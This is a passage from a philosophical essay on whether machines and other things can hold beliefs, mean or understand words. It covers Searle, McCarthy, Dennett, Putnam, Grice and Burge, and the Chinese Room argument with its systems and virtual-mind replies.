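Searle thought that all this was plainly false. He asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need content that the world could match or fail to match, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. He held that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is thereby refuted. He added that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver. Searle acknowledged that he was asserting the main point without argument.

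He also took McCarthy to be committed to saying that most of the machines in the room have beliefs, including the telephone and the light switch. This was a misreading, since McCarthy had written of most machines "capable of problem solving performance". In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. This is sometimes true of a thermostat. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, she will understand at once because she already knows how to fool people.

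The candle is a good example because it meets one of Searle's demands. The thermostat is, in a sense, wrong about the room, as a light switch never is. The example does not meet his other demands, since nobody can make sense of a nervous or superstitious thermostat. McCarthy also compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. We would not need numbers if we only had empty sets and sets with one member, but arithmetic would be awkward without 0 and 1. This justifies including the simplest case in a theory. But 0 also means that there are none of something, so Searle could accept 0 as a number and still say that a thermostat has no beliefs.

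In his response to the critics, Searle said that a person's beliefs are facts about that person, while our remarks about a thermostat's beliefs are a way of talking about our own purposes, because we designed it to do something we would otherwise do ourselves by noticing the cold. He said McCarthy had confused the two. McCarthy's tests don't settle this, because they are about when it is good to say that a machine has beliefs. If there is a further fact about whether it has them, a useful description could still be false.

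### Competence without comprehension

Dennett denies that there is any such further fact. His essay *True Believers* distinguishes ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Anyone who plays chess against a computer does this, since calculating the voltages would take far too long. For Dennett, if we can reliably predict a great deal of a thing's behaviour from this stance, it is a believer in the full sense.

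Dennett's theory does not attribute minds to everything, as Searle feared it would. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to stay there and believes it is in the best possible place, but we could already predict that without the intentional stance. With a refrigerator the stance helps a little, chiefly when something breaks. As with the drinks machine in Panama, a thermostat's few states could equally well be about something else. If we put the sensor from our refrigerator into a fish tank and connect the circuit to a water cooler, the thermostat's "belief" is now about water. A machine with many more ways of sensing and acting is harder to connect to a different environment without rebuilding it. Dennett found no point between the simple thermostat and such a machine at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

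In later work, including *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing the right thing without knowing why. This is common in nature. A cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, and soon after hatching, the blind, naked chick pushes the other eggs over the edge. There is a good reason to do this, since the foster parents will then bring it all the food. But the chick does not have to know the reason, and neither did any designer. Chicks that did this left more descendants, so the behaviour spread. He also compares a termite mound with a church by the architect Antoni Gaudí. They can look alike, but Gaudí had drawings and reasons, and no termite has a plan of the mound.

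Like the termites, a refrigerator has no grasp of the plan, but like the church, it comes from people who did. If knowledge in a thing requires human craft, a refrigerator has it and the web of Baird's spider does not, although the web may be the more ingenious device. Their different origins make no difference to their competence.

Dennett went on to argue that comprehension consists of competences and is not an extra ingredient that only some creatures have. A creature comprehends more when it has more competences and they work together. Animals on the first step only do what evolution has fitted them to do. Those on the second can also learn from reward and punishment, and those on the third can try out an action in their heads before risking it. People, on the fourth, can also use words and other tools that somebody else invented. Our refrigerator has not even reached the second step,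 because a hundred spoiled pints of milk would not change its temperature limits. On this view it makes little sense to ask at which step real understanding begins, just as nobody can name the day a child first understood money.

Searle also accepts degrees of understanding, but he puts a computer's at zero. His position and Dennett's are compatible about the refrigerator, because a scale with degrees can include zero and the refrigerator shows none of the ordinary signs of understanding. The dispute matters for things higher on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible robot that has the beliefs and desires of a dog but understands no human language. Dennett would say that it comprehends a good deal, but Searle would first want to know whether it has a mind at all.

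### "Close the door"

Suppose the refrigerator also has a small screen. Opening the door trips a switch that starts a timer, and if the door is still open after sixty seconds, the screen displays "Close the door." A boy is standing in front of the shelves, trying to decide what to eat. The words fit the situation, because the door is open, and they are useful, because he shuts it.

The words have their usual English meaning, but the person at the factory who chose them and arranged for them to appear also meant something by them. She meant that whoever was there when the door had been open for a minute should close it. She had never heard of the boy or his kitchen, but she did not need to, just as someone who paints "Keep off the grass" on a board does not need to know who will walk past. "The door" refers to the right door, though she never thought of that particular one, because she intended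 the words to apply to whichever refrigerator displayed them. The screen controls when the words appear, which a painted board cannot do.

The machine adds no meaning of its own. If the factory had loaded "Happy birthday" by mistake, the switch, the timer and the screen would work exactly as before. If the switch jams and the words appear while the door is shut, the factory has given its instruction at the wrong time, but nobody has lied, and no one at the factory believes anything false about this door. Searle's remark that our tools extend our purposes describes this case well. The woman at the factory wants strangers to shut their refrigerator doors, and the machine lets her ask them thousands of times without being there.

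McCarthy could say that the refrigerator believes the door is open and has the goal of getting it shut. That would be a useful way to explain the screen to a child, but it would not give the refrigerator an understanding of the words, since by McCarthy's own account the structure of such sentences comes from us. Dennett would agree that the refrigerator's meaning is derived, though he would add that the woman's is too, from evolution and from her language. Even if he is right, she still differs greatly from the refrigerator, because she could tell the boy why the door matters and would stop asking if he said he was cleaning the shelves.

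The boy's father may also point at the screen, without speaking, to tell his son to close the door. The words then express what the father means as well as what the factory meant. This works because father and son can both read, and the refrigerator's only part in it is to display the words.

The refrigerator holds knowledge of how to cool, both in Baird's sense and in the sense that an engineer could learn it from the machine. The words on its screen get their meaning from English and from the people who put them there. The refrigerator can handle a hot day that nobody planned for, but not a cold garage or a boy who has a good reason to leave the door open. It understands nothing, or on Dennett's view so little that the word "understand" is hardly worth using.

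## Words that nobody meant, and words people use without understanding them

Somebody at the factory chose the words on the refrigerator's screen and meant something by them. But marks can look like words or pictures when nobody meant anything by them. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling over a patch of sand. By chance its trail curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him, or a picture of him, and did not intend to depict anyone. We can see the trail as a picture of Churchill, but by itself it is no more about him than about anyone else.

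So resemblance is not enough to make one thing about another. It isn't necessary either, because the printed name "Winston Churchill" refers to Churchill and looks nothing like him. Putnam holds that a word can refer to a thing only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way, a principle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the "causal constraint". A newspaper cartoonist has such a connection to Churchill, through photographs and other people's drawings. Not every causal connection is appropriate. If Churchill had once dropped a cigar on the beach and the ant had walked round it, he would be one of the causes of the trail, but the trail would still not depict him.

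Putnam argued that nobody can intend to draw Churchill without being able to think about him. So even if the ant lacks only the intention to draw Churchill, that intention would explain how the drawing comes to be about him only if we could already explain how the thought does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the meaning of words by what people intend.

### A poem left by the waves

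In *Against Theory*, the American literary critics Knapp and Michaels (1982) imagine a walker who finds squiggles on a beach that spell out a stanza of William Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". While she is wondering who wrote it, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza underneath. She must then decide whether the words are an accident or somebody is behind them, even if this means that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth haunts the shore. P. D. Juhl had already discussed texts that a monkey types by chance or that erosion leaves on a rock, and Pettersson suggests that Knapp and Michaels drew on his examples.

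Knapp and Michaels argue that if the walker decides the marks are an accident, she must also decide that they are not words and only resemble them. If she goes on reading them as a poem, she is assuming an author, whether she notices it or not. They then add a submarine that surfaces offshore carrying scientists, one of whom shouts that it worked. The marks now have an author, so she can read them as a poem again. Knapp and Michaels conclude that a text's meaning simply is what its author intended. They were arguing against both critics who wanted a method for getting from the text to the author's intention and critics who thought that a text's meaning was indeterminate. If meaning and intention are the same thing, critics don't need a theory to get from one to the other.

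On the opposite view, a well-formed sentence keeps its meaning in the language no matter who or what produced it. Suppose the walker has decided that the waves made the poem by accident, and a French friend who reads no English asks her what it means. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to Knapp and Michaels, uses an example like this to show that the marks remain legible. The walker will translate the poem without hesitation, though if she is careful she may say "It would mean" instead of "It means". Her translation will be the same as if Wordsworth had written the lines there with a stick.

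This seems a good reason to keep word meaning, but the "would" is needed. Suppose the waves leave only the letters PAIN, which spell a word for suffering in English and for bread in French. If an English child had written them, they would be the English word, but nothing about the waves makes them one or the other. A whole stanza is very unlikely to make sense in two languages, so the question doesn't occur to us when we read the poem, but the principle is the same. We read it as English because we can make sense of it in English. The tables of logarithms are different, because the programmers chose a notation. The opposite view can claim at most that the marks have the shape of English sentences and that those sentences have a meaning.

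Even if we read the accidental poem as English, its words "my" and "she" refer to nobody. When Wordsworth wrote them, a reader could sensibly ask whose spirit it was and who the woman was, even if the answer was that he had invented them. On the beach these questions have no answer, although the words keep their dictionary meanings. And if the waves happened to spell "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", the sentence would be true, but the walker would have no reason to believe it, like a reader who happens to pick the correct table in the library of Babel.

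### What a speaker has to intend

Grice's account of speaker meaning helps to show what Knapp and Michaels got right. It starts from the distinction in *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) between natural and nonnatural uses of the verb "mean". In the natural use, if a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. In the nonnatural use, three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Words have nonnatural meaning. The marks on the beach certainly have natural meaning, since they mean that the tide has come up this far.

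For a speaker to mean something in the nonnatural sense, Grice required three intentions, which the handout *Grice on Meaning* lists separately. Where p is what the speaker means, the speaker must intend:

1. that the audience should believe that p;
2. that the audience should recognise intention 1;
3. that the audience should come to believe that p by means of recognising intention 1.

Grice showed that the first intention is not enough. A man leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan depends on hiding his intention. Adding the second intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and he wants her to see that he wants this. But the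 head would have convinced her even if she hadn't seen what he wanted, so Herod has let her know that John is dead without telling her.

A photograph and a drawing illustrate the third condition. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too friendly with another man. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it lying in his room, so it hardly matters whether he recognizes anyone's intention. If someone instead draws the same scene and shows it to him, he will learn nothing about his wife if he takes it for a doodle. He has to recognize it as an attempt to inform him. In Grice's terms, the person who made the drawing meant something by it, but the person who showed the photograph did not.

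Grice then extended the account from beliefs to other effects on an audience. A policeman who stops a car by standing in its way doesn't mean anything by it, but one who stops it by waving does, because he relies on the driver to see what he wants. The effect must also be in some sense within the audience's control. If a man blushed involuntarily whenever he recognised a certain grunt, that would not give the grunt a meaning, because recognising it would be a cause of his blushing but not a reason for it.

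The waves intend nothing, so they fail the first condition, and the other two depend on it. Nobody, therefore, meant anything by the poem on the beach. Grice held that "x meant something" is roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x", and to that extent he agreed with Knapp and Michaels. But he traced word meaning back to what speakers in general intend, so the lines can keep their meaning in English no matter who or what put them there.

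An author can also intend to write certain words without meaning anything by them. Suppose the scientists in the submarine were only testing a machine for writing on beaches, and didn't care whether anyone saw the result. The poem then has an author, as Knapp and Michaels require, but the scientists weren't trying to tell anybody anything. Similarly, when someone tries out a new pen by writing a sentence about a quick brown fox, the sentence has a meaning even though the writer isn't telling anybody about a fox. If we say that meaning is the author's intention, we have to say that the intention here is only to write an English sentence, and then we need to know what that sentence means in English. This brings back the distinction that Knapp and Michaels wanted to abolish.

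Grice added that hearers assume a speaker intends what people normally convey with the words, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, nobody brings him a bicycle pump. This presumption is very useful to the many people who don't quite know what their own words convey.

### Elms and beeches

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had exactly the same idea of both, a common tree that loses its leaves in winter. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed to a beech and said "That's an elm", he would have been wrong. So something other than his idea of the trees must make his word apply to elms and not to beeches.

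Putnam challenged a pair of assumptions that philosophers had taken for granted. The first is that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state, which one could describe without mentioning anything outside the person. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together these imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam argued against this with his best-known story, about a planet called Twin Earth.

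Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and its inhabitants speak English, but the liquid in their lakes and taps has a different and very complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and his exact double lives on Twin Earth. They have the same thoughts and feelings, and the same beliefs about what they call "water". But Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his double's applies to XYZ. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water", he would have been wrong, though nobody would have found out for about fifty years. A schoolbook on Twin Earth might contain the same sentence about boiling water on a mountain, but it would be about a different liquid.

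According to this view, called externalism about meaning, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, history and community, and not only on what is in the speaker's head. As Putnam put it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

1. Some people apply the word to particular trees, and intend it to cover whatever is of the same kind.
2. The trees themselves settle what is of the same kind. It may take botanists a long time to find out, and they may get it wrong at first.
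3. Other people pick up the word, and it keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, even if no description of the tree goes with it.
4. When there is doubt about a particular tree, speakers who cannot tell rely on those who can.
5. So "elm" refers to elms in the mouth of someone who could not pick one out.

The fourth step is what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but few can tell reliably whether a ring is gold, and everyone else relies on them. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about fungi can use the word "chanterelle" and still refer to the right mushroom. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, unlike a hammer, which one person can use. He allowed that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour. Neither did "water" in 1750, because there were no experts on it,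 so Oscar's surroundings determine what his word refers to without any help from other people.

Putnam's ideas of the two trees did differ in one way, as a defender of the older view might point out. He thought of an elm as a tree that botanists call "elm", and of a beech as a tree that botanists call "beech". But this difference doesn't show that the meanings were in his head. Suppose that on Twin Earth the two words have been switched. Putnam's double there also connects the word "elm" with the description "a tree that botanists call 'elm'", but he picks out beeches with it, because the botanists around him call beeches "elms". The description picks out a kind of tree only with the help of the community, as Putnam said.

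### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples concern what words refer to. Tyler Burge argued that the community also helps to determine what a person thinks. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He knows a good deal about it, such as that it stiffens the joints and is better to have than liver cancer, but he also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

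Burge then supposes that the same man had grown up with the same body, pains and inner speech, hearing the same words at the same times, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, he uses the word correctly when he tells the doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge argues that the word does not mean arthritis in that community, and that it is hard to see how the man could have picked up the idea of arthritis from anyone. So the man does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had it. His beliefs therefore differ between the two situations, even though everything inside him, considered apart from other people, is the same.

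The patient accepts the doctor's correction and concludes that he was wrong about his leg, because he had been trying to talk about the disease that doctors talk about. This does not fit one objection to the first step, which is that he had his own private notion all along, covering both joints and thighs, and expressed it with a word that other people use differently. In that case his belief about his thigh might well have been true, and his only mistake would have been about English. But then the natural response to the doctor would have been "Well, I have what I call arthritis".

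McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the arthritis case does not come close to showing what people have claimed for it. Åsa Wikforss proposed that the patient need not have misunderstood anything, since what doctors regard as the definition of a disease may turn out to be false. The imagined community might be our own in the future, after doctors discover that arthritis can affect more than the joints, and then both communities would have the same concept but different theories. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, replied that Wikforss confuses the patient's position with that of the person telling the story. The patient can't rule out that the doctors are wrong, but Burge can, because he stipulated that the word applies only to ailments in the joints. This reply seems right, and it shows that such cases are possible, but with a real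 patient it may be hard to say whether he lacks a concept or merely disagrees with his doctor.

Sawyer also admits that the thought experiment is not a proof. A philosopher who insists that nothing outside the head can affect a thought may still reinterpret what the patient says, but must then reinterpret many ordinary remarks too, since most of us use words we would define wrongly. Few philosophers are now willing to do that. In 2025 Sawyer told the New Statesman that "We're all externalists now", which is a slight exaggeration.

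### How little is enough?

People have to know something to use words meaningfully. Putnam imagined someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects. He can ask "Is that a tiger?" or say that tigers have mass, and the word still applies to tigers when he uses it, because of how other people use it. But if he points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is not much point in talking to him about tigers. English speakers have to know roughly what tigers look like before others will say that they know the word, but they don't have to know what an elm looks like, beyond its being a tree. Putnam pointed out that these requirements could have been different, and invented a tribe that requires everyone to be able to tell elms from beeches.

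It therefore takes very little for a word to have its usual reference when someone uses it, and rather more for that person to count as knowing the word. Suppose the keeper of a mountain hut sends her small daughter to tell the guide that the isobars are closing up. Isobars are the lines on a weather map that join places of equal air pressure, and when they lie close together there will be strong wind. The girl doesn't know this, and may suspect that isobars are some kind of animal. She repeats the sentence correctly, and the guide cancels the day's climb.

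The sentence has its usual English meaning, and it is about isobars because the girl got the word from her mother, who got it from forecasters. Her mother meant that bad weather was coming. The girl also meant something, by Grice's conditions. She wanted the guide to believe that her mother had said this, and she expected him to believe it because he could see that she was trying to tell him. It is less clear whether she also meant that the isobars were closing up. She trusts her mother, so she probably takes the sentence to be true, whatever it means. But although she knows she is carrying a message, she doesn't understand it and can't draw any conclusion from it. If the guide asked whether the wind would come from the north, she would have to run back to the hut to ask.

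A messenger who speaks no English and has memorised the sentence as a string of sounds understands less than the girl. He may not know that it is about the weather, or even that it is a statement and not a question. The guide can still learn as much from him as from the girl or from a note. By reciting the sounds, the messenger can mean that this is the message he was sent to deliver, but the words are the keeper's, and for the guide's purposes the messenger only carries them.

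Now suppose a parrot in the hut says "The kettle's boiling." Unlike the ant's trail, its words are causally connected to real kettles, because the bird copied them from the keeper. The copying also settles which language the words belong to, which was unclear with the letters PAIN. But as far as anyone can tell, the parrot doesn't want the guests to believe anything about the kettle. It says the same thing when the stove is out, and telling it that the kettle is cold makes no difference. If it squawked the sentence only when it heard the kettle whistle, guests could learn from it that the water was ready, but its cry would mean this only in the way that spots mean measles. A causal connection is therefore not enough to make a speaker, which matters for language models too, since they also learned their words from people.

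Some parrots may mean something by their words. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name objects and colours and to ask for things he wanted. A bird that says "nut" to get a nut connects the word with nuts, and perhaps intends someone to fetch one. We may doubt whether it also intends the person to recognise this intention, as Grice required, and it is not obvious how to find out. We could ask the same about a child of eighteen months, so Grice's conditions may be too demanding.

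The hut keeper's daughter, unlike the parrot in the hut, intends to use "isobars" for whatever her mother uses it for. If someone tells her that isobars are lines on a map, she will stop looking for animals. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass along a chain of speakers, held that a speaker stays in the chain only if she has a similar intention. Someone who names her dog "Elm" because she likes the sound got the word from other speakers, but she isn't talking about trees when she calls the dog.

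This intention is weaker than deference to experts. Burge later described a man who understands the word "sofa" but develops the theory that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that everyone else is wrong to think people make them to sit on. He defers to nobody, but he must intend to talk about the same objects as everyone else, or he would not be disagreeing with them. Greenberg (2007), *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, uses cases like this to argue that deference is a "red herring". Students grope towards ideas they have never heard named, and Isaac Newton reasoned about mathematical limits, often correctly, although neither he nor anyone else at the time could explain clearly what a limit was.

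Newton's case is awkward for any account that relies on other speakers, since he had nobody to defer to and no settled usage to follow. Perhaps his many correct results about particular series connected his thought to limits more firmly than his confused explanations did. If so, people may acquire an idea they only half understand in at least two ways, by taking the word from others who know more or by being able to do a lot with the idea. The girl with the message relied entirely on other people, and Newton relied on what he could do. Burge's patient did some of both, since he could say many true things about his arthritis before the doctor corrected him.

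A poem that the waves leave on a beach holds no knowledge, even if it happens to be true. Its words mean only what they would mean in English if somebody used them, and it cannot understand or answer questions. The patient knows a lot about arthritis, uses the word with its ordinary meaning, can handle questions that nobody prepared him for, and partly understands the disease. The girl's message conveys knowledge in meaningful words, but she cannot explain or apply them.

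## The Chinese Room

The messenger who memorised the sentence about isobars as a string of sounds could deliver it, but he could not have answered any questions about it. Searle imagined a man who understands his messages no better than the messenger did, yet answers every question well.

Searle's target was a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. People can usually infer more than is written in a story. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If asked whether he ate it, most of us would say no. If he was very pleased with the hamburger and left a large tip, we would say yes, although neither story mentions eating. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained a "script", a description of what usually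 happens in restaurants.

Some people concluded that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind, and he did not claim that Schank held the strong view.

### Inside the room

Searle thought a good way to test a theory of the mind was to ask what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. He knew no Chinese and doubted he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. So he imagined himself in a locked room, where people outside send in Chinese writing and instructions in English.

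1. They give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules for matching its symbols to those in the first.
3. They give him a third batch, with rules for matching its symbols to the other two and for handing back certain symbols in return.

The people outside call these batches "the script", "the story" and "the questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "the answers". He knows none of this and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

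The same people also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers look equally good. But he answers the English questions because he knows that the story is about a man and a hamburger, while in Chinese he does not even know that there is a story. His English answers show that he is neither stupid nor inattentive, so whatever he lacks in Chinese must be something he has in English that the rules did not give him.

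The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several forerunners of the story. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine so large that a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, and would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person could follow without knowing how to play chess. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle gave all the work to one person, which later helped him answer his critics.

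### Two arguments

Searle drew a narrow conclusion and a wider one. The narrow argument is about running a program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

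The wider argument is about syntax and semantics. Searle set it out in 1984, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* discusses it as his "derivation from axioms":

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same as semantics and does not suffice for it.
4. So programs by themselves are not minds and do not suffice for minds.

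If the wider argument is sound, it is a problem for psychology as well as for claims about computers, because many psychologists think that human thought is a kind of computation.

The room is supposed to show that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, replies that it shows only that the man inside doesn't understand Chinese. He imagines a world like ours in which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, much as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not themselves liquid. Nothing in Searle's story rules out that we live in such a world. Searle could answer that in Shaffer's world a law of nature, not syntax alone, produces the meaning. But brains also need the laws of nature to produce thoughts, and nobody concludes from this that brains don't produce them. Whether symbols can produce meaning then depends on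 the laws of nature, which a thought experiment can't establish.

The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the premise that programs are purely formal. By the same reasoning, following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake, because recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. A program that isn't running causes nothing, but a computer running it is a physical machine whose states cause one another. Still, the parody is less damaging than it looks, because a recipe specifies its ingredients and fails without suitable ones, whereas the same program can run on transistors, on water pipes or on Searle. Defenders of strong AI have to say that understanding, like the answer to a sum and unlike a cake, does not depend on what the machine is made of.

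### A phrase book and a rule book

A tourist with a phrase book that pairs Chinese sentences with English ones can ask for the station and know what she is asking, but she won't understand the answer. The user of Searle's rule book is in almost the opposite position. He can always reply, but he never learns what he or anyone else has said.

The rule book holds knowledge of Chinese that its user lacks, just as a refrigerator holds knowledge of cooling that its owner may lack. According to *Capish, Comprehendes, Computes?*, the book contains no semantic information, only manipulations of symbols. This is true if it means that the book never gives the meaning of a symbol. But the book meets the same conditions for holding knowledge as the unread tables did, since a reliable process produced it and somebody could decipher it. Whoever wrote the rules had to know which Chinese sentence fits a question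 about a burned hamburger, and a Chinese reader who studied them could learn a good deal about grammar and restaurants.

The man in the room might even work out what some of the symbols mean. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that anyone competent in Chinese can answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" in Chinese, so the rules must also work for arithmetic with arbitrary numbers. After enough of these questions, a patient man might notice that certain symbols behave like numerals, as Popper's successors could with the logarithms. But Searle's argument requires only that the man could follow the rules and learn nothing, which seems possible.

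The arithmetic also shows why following rules differs from storing sentences. There is no end to the sums that somebody might ask about, so no phrase book could list them all. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a "Summation Room", whose occupant cannot add but must hand out the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰⁰ such lists. A book with a separate entry for each would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a small pamphlet can do the job with a ten-by-ten table and four short procedures. One procedure takes a single digit and a three-digit number, for example 7 and 158:

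1. Find the entry for 7 and 8 in the table, which is 15. Write down the 5.
2. Find the entry for 1 (from the 15) and 5 (from the 158), which is 06. Write the 6 to the left of the 5.
3. Find the entry for 0 (from the 06) and 1 (from the 158), which is 01. Write the 1 to the left of the 6.

The result is 165. The pamphlet need not mention adding, and it does not store 165 as the answer to this question. Its rules produce the answer, as they would for a list of numbers that nobody has ever written down. A phrase book gives its user only sentences that somebody has put into it. The main thing that Searle's room adds to a printed book is that its rule book, if it could exist, would give its user sentences that its authors had never thought of.

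### The man as part of a system

Searle published his paper with comments from 27 researchers, and critics have been replying ever since. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

According to the most common reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also found it hard to believe that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce an understanding of it.

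Levesque thinks that this answer relies on a rule book that nobody could write. He claims that no book could enable a man to converse perfectly in Chinese and leave him ignorant of the language. A book could certainly teach him Chinese, for example by telling him to translate each question into English, think of a reply and translate it back, although that book would rely on the English he already knows. Levesque offers the Summation Room as evidence for his claim. A person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't recognise the digits. Conversation is far more complicated than addition, so it should be even harder to produce without understanding.

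It is fair to say that such a person can add. But if he has six eggs in one basket and seven in another, the pamphlet won't help him find out how many he has, because he doesn't know that the signs have anything to do with eggs. The man with the memorised rule book also has a skill he cannot apply. If a stranger in Beijing asks him in writing about hamburgers, he will answer perfectly, but he cannot ask for one when he is hungry, because no rule connects his hunger with a symbol. Levesque may be right that the man has learned to do something difficult, but Searle is right that he does not understand Chinese.

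Even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that part of a person can do things that the person cannot. On one account, something in a cricketer's brain solves tensor equations when he catches a ball, though he may never have heard of a tensor. Searle had considered the idea of a Chinese "subsystem" in the man's head and said that it would be no better off than the man. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the man knows, and the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem knows more. Searle also objected that if we credit the subsystem with understanding because it takes in and puts out information, we must credit the stomach too. The stomach is a poor comparison,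 since it can't answer questions about a story, such as whether a customer ate his hamburger.

Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, because its supporters just insist that the system must understand. Shaffer agrees that the usual versions beg the question. But Searle claimed to have a proof, so his critics need only show that his argument doesn't rule out the system's understanding. I think they have done that, but they haven't shown that the system understands.

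### Dr Jekyll's Chinese

John McCarthy gave the reply a more interesting form in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the man who has memorised the rules Mr Hyde, and the process that carries on the Chinese conversation Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy claimed that Jekyll does, provided that he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Jekyll and Hyde take turns with one body in Robert Louis Stevenson's novel, but in Searle's example they are present at the same time, because Hyde carries out a program that specifies Jekyll.

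This became known as the virtual mind reply. Its supporters say that running the program might create a new mind, as a games console creates characters whose abilities are not the console's own. They do not claim that the man, the paper and the rules together understand anything.

The philosopher David Cole argued that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody understands the Chinese questions. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what somebody did in a restaurant, but Searle meant his argument to cover programs that can talk about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole has the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast, because nothing about him affects them except his industriousness, not even his memories and opinions. So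 if anybody understands the questions, it is not Searle. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knows the other. The two respondents could not both be the man who follows the rules.

But a novelist can also write a diary for a character who is taller than she is and eats a different breakfast, and the character has no mind of its own. Cole's questions show whose mind it would be if there were one, but they don't show that there is one. The comparison is imperfect because the novelist understands the diary, while the man in the room understands nothing that he writes. The programmers understood the rules, but if someone asks about a breakfast that no programmer thought of, the apt answer doesn't express any thought they had. This is the best reason for taking the virtual mind seriously. A sceptic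 can say that the programmers' general knowledge and the rules are enough to account for the answer, as general knowledge of addition and a pamphlet account for 165.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a disembodied understanding should arise beside a person who is merely carrying out instructions, without affecting that person's consciousness. Many people probably agree. But it would also be hard to believe that a wet, grey lump of cells could understand Chinese if we did not know that brains do.

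### Putting the room inside a robot

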